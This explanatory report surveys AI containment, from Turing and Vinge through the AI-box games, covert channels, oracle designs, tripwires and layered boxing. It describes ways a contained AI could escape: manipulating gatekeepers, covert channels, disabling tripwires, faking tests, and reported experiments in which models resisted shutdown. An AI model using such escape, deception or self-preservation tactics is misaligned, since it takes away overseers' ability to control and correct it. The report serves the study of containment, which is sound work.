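# Containing a Superintelligence: Control Through Machines, Persuasion of People, and the Practical Limits

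## The argument and its terms

In AI safety, containment, also called boxing or confinement, means keeping an AI from affecting the world except through channels its operators approve. People have doubted that this would work on a machine much cleverer than its keepers for about as long as computers have existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The modern version concerns superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument is that such a system could pursue its ends by operating machines and networks or by getting people to act for it, and that it would be hard to contain with barriers and off switches.

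In steps, the argument runs:

1. An AI has an aim that its operators do not share.
2. It can affect the world, through machines or through people.
3. It is better than its operators at finding ways to do so.
4. Those who try to contain it must close every way, while it needs only one.

If all four hold, containment probably fails eventually. The same reasoning applies to an off switch, which is one more obstacle to get around.

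The argument depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. That definition more or less builds in the conclusion that the AI would win. The narrower definition, which covers only cognitive tasks, is the better one to use because it leaves the disputed question open. That question is whether being better at thinking makes a system better at getting things done despite obstacles such as locks and suspicious colleagues.

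Operators could leave the AI no channel to the world, but nobody would pay to run a machine with no output. Even an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, has a channel through the people who read its answers. An agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as browsers, code and email, has many more channels, because its operators opened them to get work done. A gatekeeper, meaning anyone with the power to loosen or remove an AI's containment, decides how wide those channels are.

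AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, supports the claim about skill with a comparison to chess. An ordinary player facing Magnus Carlsen cannot predict his moves (anyone who could would be as good as Carlsen) but can predict the result. People who repeat the analogy often leave out the site's condition that it works only where the space of strategies is large and complex. Carlsen cannot beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. AISafety.info replies that the real world is complex enough, which is true of the world at large, but containment is meant to make the AI's part of the world small and simple. We therefore can't tell from the analogy whether a locked-down server with a person on watch is more like chess or more like noughts and crosses.

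The asymmetry between one gap and every gap is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there are 100 separate ways out, and the operators have closed each with 99 per cent reliability. If failures are independent, the chance that all 100 are shut is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so there is probably a gap somewhere. The AI still has to find it before anyone notices the search. And the same arithmetic works against the AI as soon as it attempts anything elaborate: a plan with 100 necessary steps, each 99 per cent likely to succeed, also comes off only 37 per cent of the time. Getting out may take a single gap. Doing something large afterwards takes many successes in a row, and at that stage it is people who may need only one. Escape is therefore a much smaller event than takeover, which means an AI, or a group of AIs, gaining enough power that people can no longer stop or correct it.

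### Why an AI might resist

Mismatched aims are easy to produce in small systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That agent had no reason to fight anyone, though, and the containment argument needs an AI that does. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known account of such a reason, which he called instrumental convergence. For almost any aim, such as curing a disease, more computers and money would make success likelier, and an AI that is switched off can't pursue the aim at all. So an AI that plans towards the cure has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave it either as a goal. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) builds a six-premise argument for catastrophe around this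 incentive.

Philosophers dispute how far the reasoning goes. Many people could use more money but would not rob a bank, because they also care about others and about the law. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to separate the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power at humanity's expense. The second claim needs much stronger assumptions about what else the agent values, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not supply them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the idea in decision theory and finds that it contains an element of truth but is perhaps of limited predictive use. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence is the most likely agent to be in that position,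 so this exception should worry anyone reassured by the other findings. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the premise, concedes that an argument about direction alone can establish that an agent has an incentive but cannot predict what it will do.

Experiments have not settled the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. A team at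 Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Much of this looks to me like overly literal task completion rather than self-preservation.

 In plainer words, most of these models seem to have taken the order to finish their task too literally.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and the systems are now well behind the frontier. It is therefore still open whether an AI would have an aim its operators do not share and a reason to resist them. The question of containment arises only if this is sometimes true, so we assume in the rest of this report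 that the AI has both.

### Machines on both sides

Below, "mechanical means" refers to ways an AI could act on the world through machines, computer networks and infrastructure without needing anyone's agreement. For example, it might break into a server, copy itself to another computer or send commands to a pump. The phrase could also describe physical measures people might use against the AI, such as a locked room, a switch that cuts the power, or an air gap, which is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. This report calls those measures "physical safeguards".

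AISafety.info supposes that a superintelligence could out-hack thousands of the most talented humans working for millennia. This describes its skill but gives little information about the targets available to it. An air gap removes most of those targets, but some remain because of covert channels, which are paths that carry information out of a system without being intended to.

Physical safeguards also depend on people. An off switch works only if somebody decides to press it, so an AI could defeat the switch by talking that person out of pressing it. Engineers usually call a contained environment a sandbox, and Bengio and colleagues define sandboxing as restricting an AI system's ability to *directly* affect the external world. A sandboxed AI can still affect the world indirectly, through whoever reads its output. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo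 Research, advise developers to limit both an AI's affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for acting) and its permissions (its authorisation to use them). They also advise planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of each.

### Ways of moving people

Persuasion, the broad term, means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. For example, an AI persuades its gatekeeper honestly if it presents a correct calculation that a network connection would halve the time needed to develop a vaccine, and the gatekeeper then connects the AI.

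Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief that serves the deceiver's aim. For example, the AI deletes a file, says it was already missing, and asks for a connection to fetch a new copy.

Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, whether or not it involves saying anything false. For example, an AI that learns its gatekeeper approves requests carelessly at the end of a night shift, and saves its risky requests for then, is manipulating the gatekeeper even if everything in the requests is true.

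Definitions of persuasion differ. Bengio and colleagues exclude force and coercion, and therefore blackmail, while the broad definition above includes threats because they are communications. The broad definition also includes paying people, which AISafety.info calls perhaps the most straightforward method. Security specialists use the term social engineering for getting past a safeguard by tricking or persuading the people who operate it.

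According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation as separate risks. An AI that got past a gatekeeper by manipulating them would pose both risks.

### What people would lose

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or halt AI systems, whether or not an AI has seized power. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive form, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. Takeover, in the sense used in the containment argument, is an extreme case of the active form.

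Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can regain it. Stix and colleagues found that the International AI Safety Report defines it as having no clear way back, whereas the EU code does not necessarily treat it as irreversible. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as human extinction would be. The bounded category allows for an AI that gets out, does enormous damage and is still stopped, a possibility that arguments about superintelligence tend to skip by going straight from escape to extinction.

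All of these definitions concern control over an AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also not be certain to happen anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise.

Achieving goals reliably takes a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat senses the temperature, decides whether the room needs heat, turns the heating on or off, and senses again. The loop can work perfectly and the room will still stay cold if the heater is too weak for a blizzard. Chin and colleagues take this point from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a system needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances its environment produces. They also distinguish what a system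 can do from what it will do in practice. A powerful heater may be set never to run at full power, just as there may be an off switch that nobody is willing to press.

The loop gives a fairly concrete way to compare the AI's two routes. An AI can break the loop by deceiving an operator, which corrupts what the operator senses; by persuading a gatekeeper, which changes the decision; or by mechanically disabling a switch, which blocks the intervention.

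People can therefore lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts so swamped with AI-generated fake evidence that judges can no longer do their job, even though no machine has taken it over. They say such losses don't require anything close to superintelligence and have existed for a long time. The definition is broad enough to cover both an overwhelmed court and the end of human government, so it doesn't by itself distinguish how bad a given loss is. It still matters for containment because an AI could stop its operators from interfering without ruling them, simply by leaving them unable to act.

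How much could an AI achieve through machines if no person helped it, or through persuasion if it could operate no machines, and would either be enough alone? In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists control of physical systems and the ability to persuade people among four requirements for extermination, but escape or takeover might need less. Each route also takes time, whether to build factories or to gain strangers' trust, and it is not obvious how much of that time a faster mind could save.

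## First doubts about confinement, and the AI-box games (1951 to 2013)

Alan Turing mentioned the off switch almost in passing in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. If machines came to think better than people, he said, then even if we could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He was conceding that the switch might work, rather than proposing it, and saying that the humiliation would remain. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years. He was bleaker in another talk from about the same time. Machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, he said, and at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, though he didn't explain how they would get past the switch. Historians still argue about how much of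 this he meant as a joke.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, came closer to the problem. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than itself. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often drop this condition. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

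The condition is odd, though, because operators can trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if the machine is already docile, which is when they need the advice least. If the machine isn't docile, the advice may be a trap, and the people checking it are less intelligent than the machine.

### A prisoner who thinks faster than the guards

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human position, but argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine their results and use them safely. The book also proposed a sealed laboratory for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute explains that a centimetre of wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like kilometres of wall around a person, and that a spark of static electricity can incinerate the device. The design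 seems fairly good for holding tiny machines, but it suits an AI badly because the operators want the AI's words to come through the wall.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, answered Drexler at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to being shut in your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that within some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

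With a factor of a million, the prisoner gets

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{hours}}{8{,}766\ \text{hours per year}} \approx 114\ \text{years}$$

of thought for every hour that passes outside. One year of thought takes about 32 seconds, so five years would be over before a guard had made a cup of tea.

Vinge's text exists in more than one version, and the versions differ on this point. In the edited version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner just comes up with "a way to escape". The magazine *Whole Earth Review* seems to have run this version that winter, but a LessWrong user, satchlj, quotes a third wording that mixes the other two, so it is hard to be sure what the magazine printed.

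The change matters because a way to escape could be mechanical, such as a loose window, while helpful advice works through the masters. Suppose they ask for a better way to run their power grid, and the prisoner's design really is better but needs a cable from the grid to the house. The masters get what they wanted, and no one ever decides to release the prisoner.

Vinge also objected to Drexler's other suggestion, which was to build rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that competition would then favour the dangerous models. The same incentive works against physical boxes, because a machine that can only send short messages to a suspicious reader is worth less to its owner than one with full access to the company's computers.

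The weakness in the prisoner argument is that thinking faster doesn't speed up the data link. If a guard takes one minute to type a reply, the prisoner waits 1.9 years for it. A two-hour conversation lasts 228 years for the prisoner and brings in only 120 replies, or perhaps 5,000 words. Nobody can work out the make of a lock from 5,000 words that don't bear on it, however long they think.

But a short answer can reveal a lot if the question is well chosen. Twenty honest yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in a million, and the prisoner has nearly two years to choose each question. So a lot depends on what the prisoner knows at the start and whether the guards answer honestly. Vinge's prisoner is an adult who knows how houses and people work. An AI that had read most of what people have written on those subjects would start with similar knowledge, though it might know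 nothing about the particular guard.

Slowness can also protect the people guarding a confined AI. Drexler wanted people to examine the AI's results before using them, and they don't have to match its pace, so they could spend a month on one page.

Vinge himself thought the quality of thinking mattered more than its speed. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and a mind that thinks better "strong superhumanity". He guessed that the weak kind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which seems generous, since each week would be 19,000 years for the mind. To illustrate the gap, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it would not. This is a problem for the prisoner argument, because the prisoner's only advantage is speed. The argument works only if a human mind could find a way out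 of the house given enough time. It may well be able to, since humans built the house. The comparison gives no figures for a strongly superhuman mind, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what such a mind would be like.

### Yudkowsky's games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that later became MIRI, tested whether a human playing the part of a confined AI could persuade someone to release him. People kept telling him that they would keep an AI in sealed hardware, talk to it through a text channel, and never let it out whatever it typed. He offered to play the AI over a private chat channel and to pay the other player $10 if he couldn't talk them into releasing him.

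Yudkowsky wrote up a protocol after the first two games. These are the main rules:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for an agreed minimum time, at least two hours, but can resist by any means, including illogic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI player can lie and manipulate freely, but can't offer or threaten anything in real life.
- The AI player decides how tests inside the story turn out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply announce one, and it counts as a real cure.
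- There is one gatekeeper, who has sole authority to release the AI and also has the last word on what the rules mean.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.
- Neither player ever reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Because the release must be voluntary, the AI player doesn't win even if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game therefore leaves out the scenario Vinge described at the symposium, in which the masters take some useful advice and free the prisoner as a side effect. One AI player who lost a later game complained that the gatekeeper had stalled like a bureaucracy for two hours and twenty minutes. Under the rules, this counted as successful containment, although by then the AI had obtained the medical databases of the top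 500 American hospitals, round-the-clock video from people's phones, and the release of nanobots into the atmosphere.

Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers both let him out. Nathan Russell played in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played that July for $20. The players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though Yudkowsky says he kept to the AI player's side of the later protocol. He told the mailing list where he had announced the results that the game with McFadzean lasted about four hours, so McFadzean could have left with his $20 after two.

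People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out while he played the AI. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. In all, he won three of his five games, and a sceptical wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, gives the same total.

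Russell and McFadzean could earn a few dollars by refusing, while the later gatekeepers stood to lose far more by giving in. Yudkowsky won both of the first two games but only one of the next three. Real stakes may have made the later gatekeepers more determined, but five games are too few to tell. The players' attitudes also differed. The first two had said that they couldn't imagine what an AI could say to change their minds, whereas Yudkowsky thought the later ones were just curious.

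### Corwin, Tuxedage and others

Justin Corwin played many more games than Yudkowsky. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he ran 26 trials with no time limit, and the gatekeepers let him out in many of them but not all. He approached the subjects himself, so they hadn't volunteered out of interest in the game. That should make these the most informative games, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable count of the releases. A commenter on *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a 2013 post by another player, Tuxedage, recalled a series that was probably Corwin's. The commenter remembered everyone giving in except one fundamentalist Christian, who thought that artificial intelligence was immoral and refused to discuss it past a certain point. The commenter described their own memory as "extremely fallible", so it would be unwise to quote a figure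 of 25 releases in 26 games.

Tuxedage had lost as the AI in January 2013. The title of the September post mentions two wins, but Tuxedage won one of them as gatekeeper, by keeping the AI in the box. In the other game Tuxedage played the AI, and a user called SoundLogic let it out. Tuxedage had also taken away the gatekeepers' easiest defence with new rules that barred them from browsing other websites during the game or typing "k" after every statement without considering it.

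The post describes the tactics only in general terms. Tuxedage worked from a script, recommended emotional trickery, and had a last resort that depended on making the gatekeeper lose their sense of reality. Most of this is manipulation, and it may not have involved an excellent argument for releasing an AI. When another user asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision, SoundLogic said no after some thought. The feeling that it was right had lasted "quite a while", long enough for SoundLogic to type the words that released the AI.

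By the end of 2013 Tuxedage had lost two more games and won two more, and reported a record of three wins and three losses. That total is correct only if it excludes the win as gatekeeper, so it probably counts only games played as the AI.

People have kept playing the game. About a decade later, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* described a game between its author, Datawitch, and a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had no doubt of winning. No money was at stake, and Ra was, in Datawitch's opinion, smart and charismatic but not excessively so. Datawitch gave in, exhausted, after about four hours.

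### What the wins are worth

If even one of these releases was genuine, messages in a chat window can persuade someone to release the AI even when they are determined not to. The AI players had no speed advantage or superhuman intelligence, so a superintelligence should do at least as well at the same game. It is less clear that real containment would work like the game.

Because the transcripts were kept secret, outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky said that he didn't want people to read a transcript and conclude that they wouldn't have fallen for it. This is a reasonable worry, because a good manipulator would have tried something else on them. Commenters under Datawitch's post suspected that some gatekeepers wanted the AI to win so that people would take AI safety more seriously. If that is how some AI players got out, we can learn very little about a real AI from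 their wins. One commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read each log and answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. Another user had already done something similar for the SoundLogic game, reading the log and confirming that the players had followed the rules. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

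Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the same mailing list, raised a different doubt in July 2002. The gatekeepers had said they were firmly committed, but Finney asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, because a change of mind would then be much more impressive. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page as a recommendation.

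The players also volunteered, and we mostly hear about the surprising outcomes. Yudkowsky played five games as the AI and Tuxedage played six, and the AI got out in 6 of the 11, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often a typical gatekeeper would give in. A gatekeeper who just refuses for two hours has little to write about, and one commenter under Datawitch's post admitted to having won as gatekeeper without reporting it. In the September post, Tuxedage calls the problem "ridiculously easy" but says further down that gatekeepers should win by default and that exceptions are a statistical anomaly. In the comments, Tuxedage could point to only one other AI player besides Yudkowsky who had won.

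The games also had lower stakes than confining a real AI would. Every gatekeeper knew that there was no AI and that releasing it would hurt nobody, so they had less reason to refuse. In the comments on Datawitch's post, at least two people offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could persuade them to release the AI, and one of them predicted that nobody would accept. Even a $10,000 loss is tiny next to a catastrophe. But the pretence also limited what the AI player could offer. Yudkowsky could only offer a pretend cure for cancer, and a gatekeeper with a sick child would find a real one much harder to turn down. It's not obvious which of these effects is larger.

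### Just saying no

The most common reaction to the game is that the gatekeeper can type "no" every few minutes and collect the money. This is correct within the game, where a gatekeeper who really does this can't lose. Tuxedage similarly advises gatekeepers to commit in advance to refusing, give half-hearted replies to hard questions, and remember that "illogic is on your side".

It wouldn't be much use outside the game. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, Decivre pointed out that people who only want to keep an AI imprisoned can store it on a hard drive and never run it. Real gatekeepers would want something from the machine. They could use it as an oracle and refuse every request for release, but that wouldn't protect them from answers like the helpful advice Vinge described.

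Another participant in the thread, Arenamontanus, passed on a colleague's counterexample: real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, and very few get out that way. A prisoner serving thirty years has as much time to think as Vinge's prisoner gets in 16 minutes, but has the full thirty years to try to persuade people. Arenamontanus thought that prisons hold because they are systems, with checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal guards, so convincing one person isn't enough. Decivre added that prison therapists talk to inmates constantly and never have the keys. Yudkowsky's protocol excludes these safeguards by giving one person both the conversation and the keys, though he listed committees of gatekeepers as a variant that others could try. A committee would help less if the same approach worked on all of its members.

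So the games probably understate what a careful organisation could do. But a prison, unlike an AI developer, doesn't need its inmates to produce anything. If it hired them out as engineers and paid the guards a share of the profits, the guards would have a reason to relax the rules even if nobody persuaded them to. Vinge's remark about competition applies here too. In the comments, Datawitch notes that OpenAI and Google gave their AIs internet access within a few months of launching them, and another commenter attributes this kind of decision to the need to pay for the research.

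## Designs for containment and a proof of its limits (2012 to 2021)

Computer engineers faced a version of the containment problem long before any AI needed containing. In the early 1970s, many people shared one large computer, and a customer might run a program that belonged to someone else. If the program calculated taxes, the customer had to give it private figures that its owner might want to see. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how the customer could stop the program from passing those figures on. Such a leak is harder to detect than a wrong tax calculation because it usually leaves no evidence.

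The program might leak the figures in an obvious way, by saving them in a file for its owner to open later or storing them until the owner next runs it. A less obvious route is the bill, because the owner gets a copy. The program could run up a charge of $10.37 in which the 37 stands for something. It could also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while a second program on the same computer decoded the pattern from changes in its own speed. Lampson introduced the term covert channel for routes like this last one.

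Total isolation would stop all of this, but a program that can't call any other program, even the operating system, can do very little. Lampson therefore suggested letting the customer decide everything that enters each channel. The customer can calculate the bill from the owner's published prices. The operating system can slow the program down or add unnecessary disk reads until the workload follows a pattern the customer sets. Lampson thought this was simple in concept but might take a lot of resources. He said a customer who could accept some leakage might just limit how much the covert channels could carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

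Someone also has to find the channels first. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. His examples were only the ones he had been able to think of, and a superintelligence could presumably think of more.

Lampson's program has an accomplice outside who knows how to read its signals, but an AI may have none. A message hidden in the AI's electricity use achieves nothing unless somebody, or another copy of the AI, is looking for it. But Lampson could trust the customer with the results, whereas in AI containment the customer is the gatekeeper and the results themselves may do the damage. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel, meaning one the designers included on purpose. Lampson's method can't protect the person reading the terminal, because it requires the customer to specify the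 output beforehand, and a customer who could do that wouldn't need to ask.

### An oracle and its readers

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at the University of Oxford, examined how to control and use an oracle, an AI that has little more than a terminal. They recommended running it on hardware in one known place rather than across the internet, keeping that hardware apart from any machinery the oracle could operate, and restricting how it communicates. Engineers are fairly familiar with this kind of work. The three thought the human element was the weakest point and called social engineering the oracle's "fastest way to getting power".

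An oracle starts with no money, machines or network connection, but it talks to people who have all three. Building a robot from inside a sealed room would be nearly impossible, but the oracle might need only an afternoon to persuade someone who owns one. The AI-box games had already given some reason to doubt that a reader determined to resist its arguments would succeed.

A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists traps and social engineering among the dangers, and adds that people might become dependent on the oracle. Even without trickery, a hospital that has followed an oracle's advice for ten years and let its specialists go would lack the expertise to overrule it.

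The same paper still concludes that oracles are strictly safer than general AIs. This seems right if the operators are equally careful with both, because an agent can send its users any message that an oracle could, and can also do other things. But people who believe that an oracle is harmless might act on an answer that they would have checked if it had come from an agent.

### What a narrow channel costs

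If words are the danger, operators can ration them. The unit for this is the bit, which is the amount of information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A string of *n* such answers can single out one of

$$2^n$$

possible messages. For prose, a rough figure comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter.

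| What the oracle may send | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| A page of prose (about 3,000 letters) | about 3,000 | about 10<sup>900</sup> |

An oracle that gives twenty one-bit answers has very little room to persuade anyone. Together, the answers can encode about a million different messages, which is enough to spell out any four-letter string (there are 456,976) but not every five-letter string (there are nearly 12 million).

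The same twenty answers can be a lot of help. If chemists have listed a million candidate drugs, an honest oracle can point to the best one. A narrow channel is enough here because the operators already have the list. When they can't write one, the oracle has to send the design itself, which takes a wider channel. The RNA molecule in a Covid vaccine is about 4,000 letters long in an alphabet of four, or 8,000 bits. A channel wide enough for that design could also carry more than two pages of argument for giving the oracle a network connection.

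The total output also matters, since 3,000 yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as the page. Operators could wipe the oracle's memory after each answer, as Lampson required of a confined program, to make it harder to build up a message over many questions.

The protocol in *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) rations an AI's answers about as strictly as possible by allowing only "safe questions". Each has two possible answers that look equally likely beforehand, and people could work out the right one without the AI. A group of experts might also review the question first. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a version in which the operators securely shuffle the answers before reading them out, so the AI can't use their order to spell a message. An oracle under these rules mostly saves time. Few questions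 about, say, curing a disease seem likely to qualify and still be worth asking.

Counting bits also ignores how much depends on the answer. "Is it safe to connect you to the network?" takes one bit to answer, and a false yes could end the containment. Asked to choose among the million drugs, a dishonest oracle could pick one that works well in trials but causes harm ten years later. A narrow channel limits how much the AI can argue, but the operators still have to check its answers and avoid questions on which everything depends.

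### Bostrom's four methods

Narrowing the channel is a form of boxing, the first of four ways to limit an AI's capabilities that Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the four. Boxing covers physical barriers as well as limits on information. Bostrom objects that even a minimal channel can't fully guarantee safety, while complete isolation, for instance inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, gives up the benefits of having the AI.

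Operators could instead give the AI an incentive to cooperate by offering a reward that only they can provide. But the AI may see a risk that they will withhold the reward or fail to notice when it has done what they asked. Taking control of the reward would remove both risks. So the method works best on an AI that is too weak to take control of the reward, and therefore less dangerous to begin with.

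Stunting means running the AI on slow hardware or keeping information from it. Too much stunting makes the AI useless, but with too little it may work out what the operators were hiding. People disagree about how much a superintelligence could infer from scraps of information. Babcock and colleagues contrast Eliezer Yudkowsky, who speculated that a very small amount of data would reveal much of how the world works, with Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, who argued that knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. They add that an AI able to run experiments could learn about its surroundings through laborious investigation, as people did.

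The last method is the tripwire, which shuts the AI down automatically if it does something alarming. Bostrom thought tripwires could be useful during development but doubted that they would catch a full superintelligence, partly because an AI in control of its own hardware might find the tripwire and remove it. Babcock and colleagues suggest internal barriers to stop the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they are. They also distinguish *technical* tripwires, which react to events such as the AI altering its own code, from *semantic* ones, which react to the content of its plans. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design the semantic kind, because nobody knew what algorithms a very capable AI would use.

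A tripwire can also fail because staff switch it off. If it makes a thousand checks a day and one in a thousand is a false alarm, it will shut down the project about once a day, and somebody will soon be tempted to disable it. Babcock and colleagues warn of developers doing this.

Bostrom concluded that limiting an AI's capabilities could only be a temporary measure, and that people would eventually have to give it aims they found acceptable.

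### Containment for testing

By this time even the people designing containment expected it to fail eventually. Yampolskiy hoped that his protocol "might delay" the harm while people got some benefit from the machine. Babcock and colleagues, expanding on their 2016 paper, agreed that containment is "not a long-term solution". They wanted to use it while researchers tested an AI that they hoped would learn what people value, or at least let its makers find and fix its faults. An AI with both properties wouldn't need a box, but developers are unlikely to get them right on the first try.

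The barriers around an AI have to protect the tests run on it as well as the outside world. An AI with bad aims would have a reason to falsify its test results, tamper with the monitoring, or leave dormant copies of itself in the hardware. An air gap stops none of these, since they all happen on the AI's side of it.

Babcock and colleagues sort containment by how much it burdens the researchers. Light containment uses cheap, convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). It suits groups that don't expect to build anything dangerous but could be surprised. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as using specialised hardware or stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for superintelligence, and includes measures such as limiting the AI's output to a handful of shuffled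 yes-or-no answers or housing it in a very inaccessible data centre.

Much as Vinge had warned, competition discourages heavy containment. The measures that a superintelligence would call for are the ones developers are least likely to use, because they slow the work so much.

Babcock and colleagues checked the major products for isolating software and found that each had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. They were also concerned about the drivers for the graphics chips that AI systems run on, because these drivers are complicated and need deep access to the hardware. Their guidelines therefore recommend several dissimilar layers of containment, with alarms that go off when the AI breaks through one of them. Turchin (2021) took a similar approach, borrowing from the safety engineering of nuclear power stations. He considered boxing a poor solution by itself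 but thought it could stop some treacherous AIs as one measure among several.

Layers help a great deal if they fail independently. When each of five layers stops 90 per cent of attempts, the chance that an attempt gets through all five is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. The alarms matter because an AI that could keep trying unnoticed would eventually succeed. And a gatekeeper with the authority to open all five layers turns them into a single layer. The guidelines point out that few people need to deal with the AI directly, so an organisation can screen and train them carefully, though those few may face "extremely clever trickery". Messages might also reach people with no training at all. Someone who plugs in a cable because a note asked them to may have no idea that it matters.

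The guidelines advise against giving an AI books on psychology, negotiation or computer security, or the manuals for its own software. That was feasible for an AI that learned only from Atari games, although Babcock and colleagues recognised that an AI can hardly learn what people value without learning about people. Stunting of this kind is no longer really possible for general-purpose language models, because developers have since trained them on large parts of the public internet, which includes all of that material and a good deal of writing about AI containment.

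Testing in a box also relies on behaviour inside the box predicting behaviour outside it. An AI that wants to get out, and realises that it is being tested, has a strong reason to behave well until the test is over. A proof that the program was harmless would give more assurance than any number of good test results.

### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method could supply such proofs. They posted their paper online in 2016, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2021. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever.

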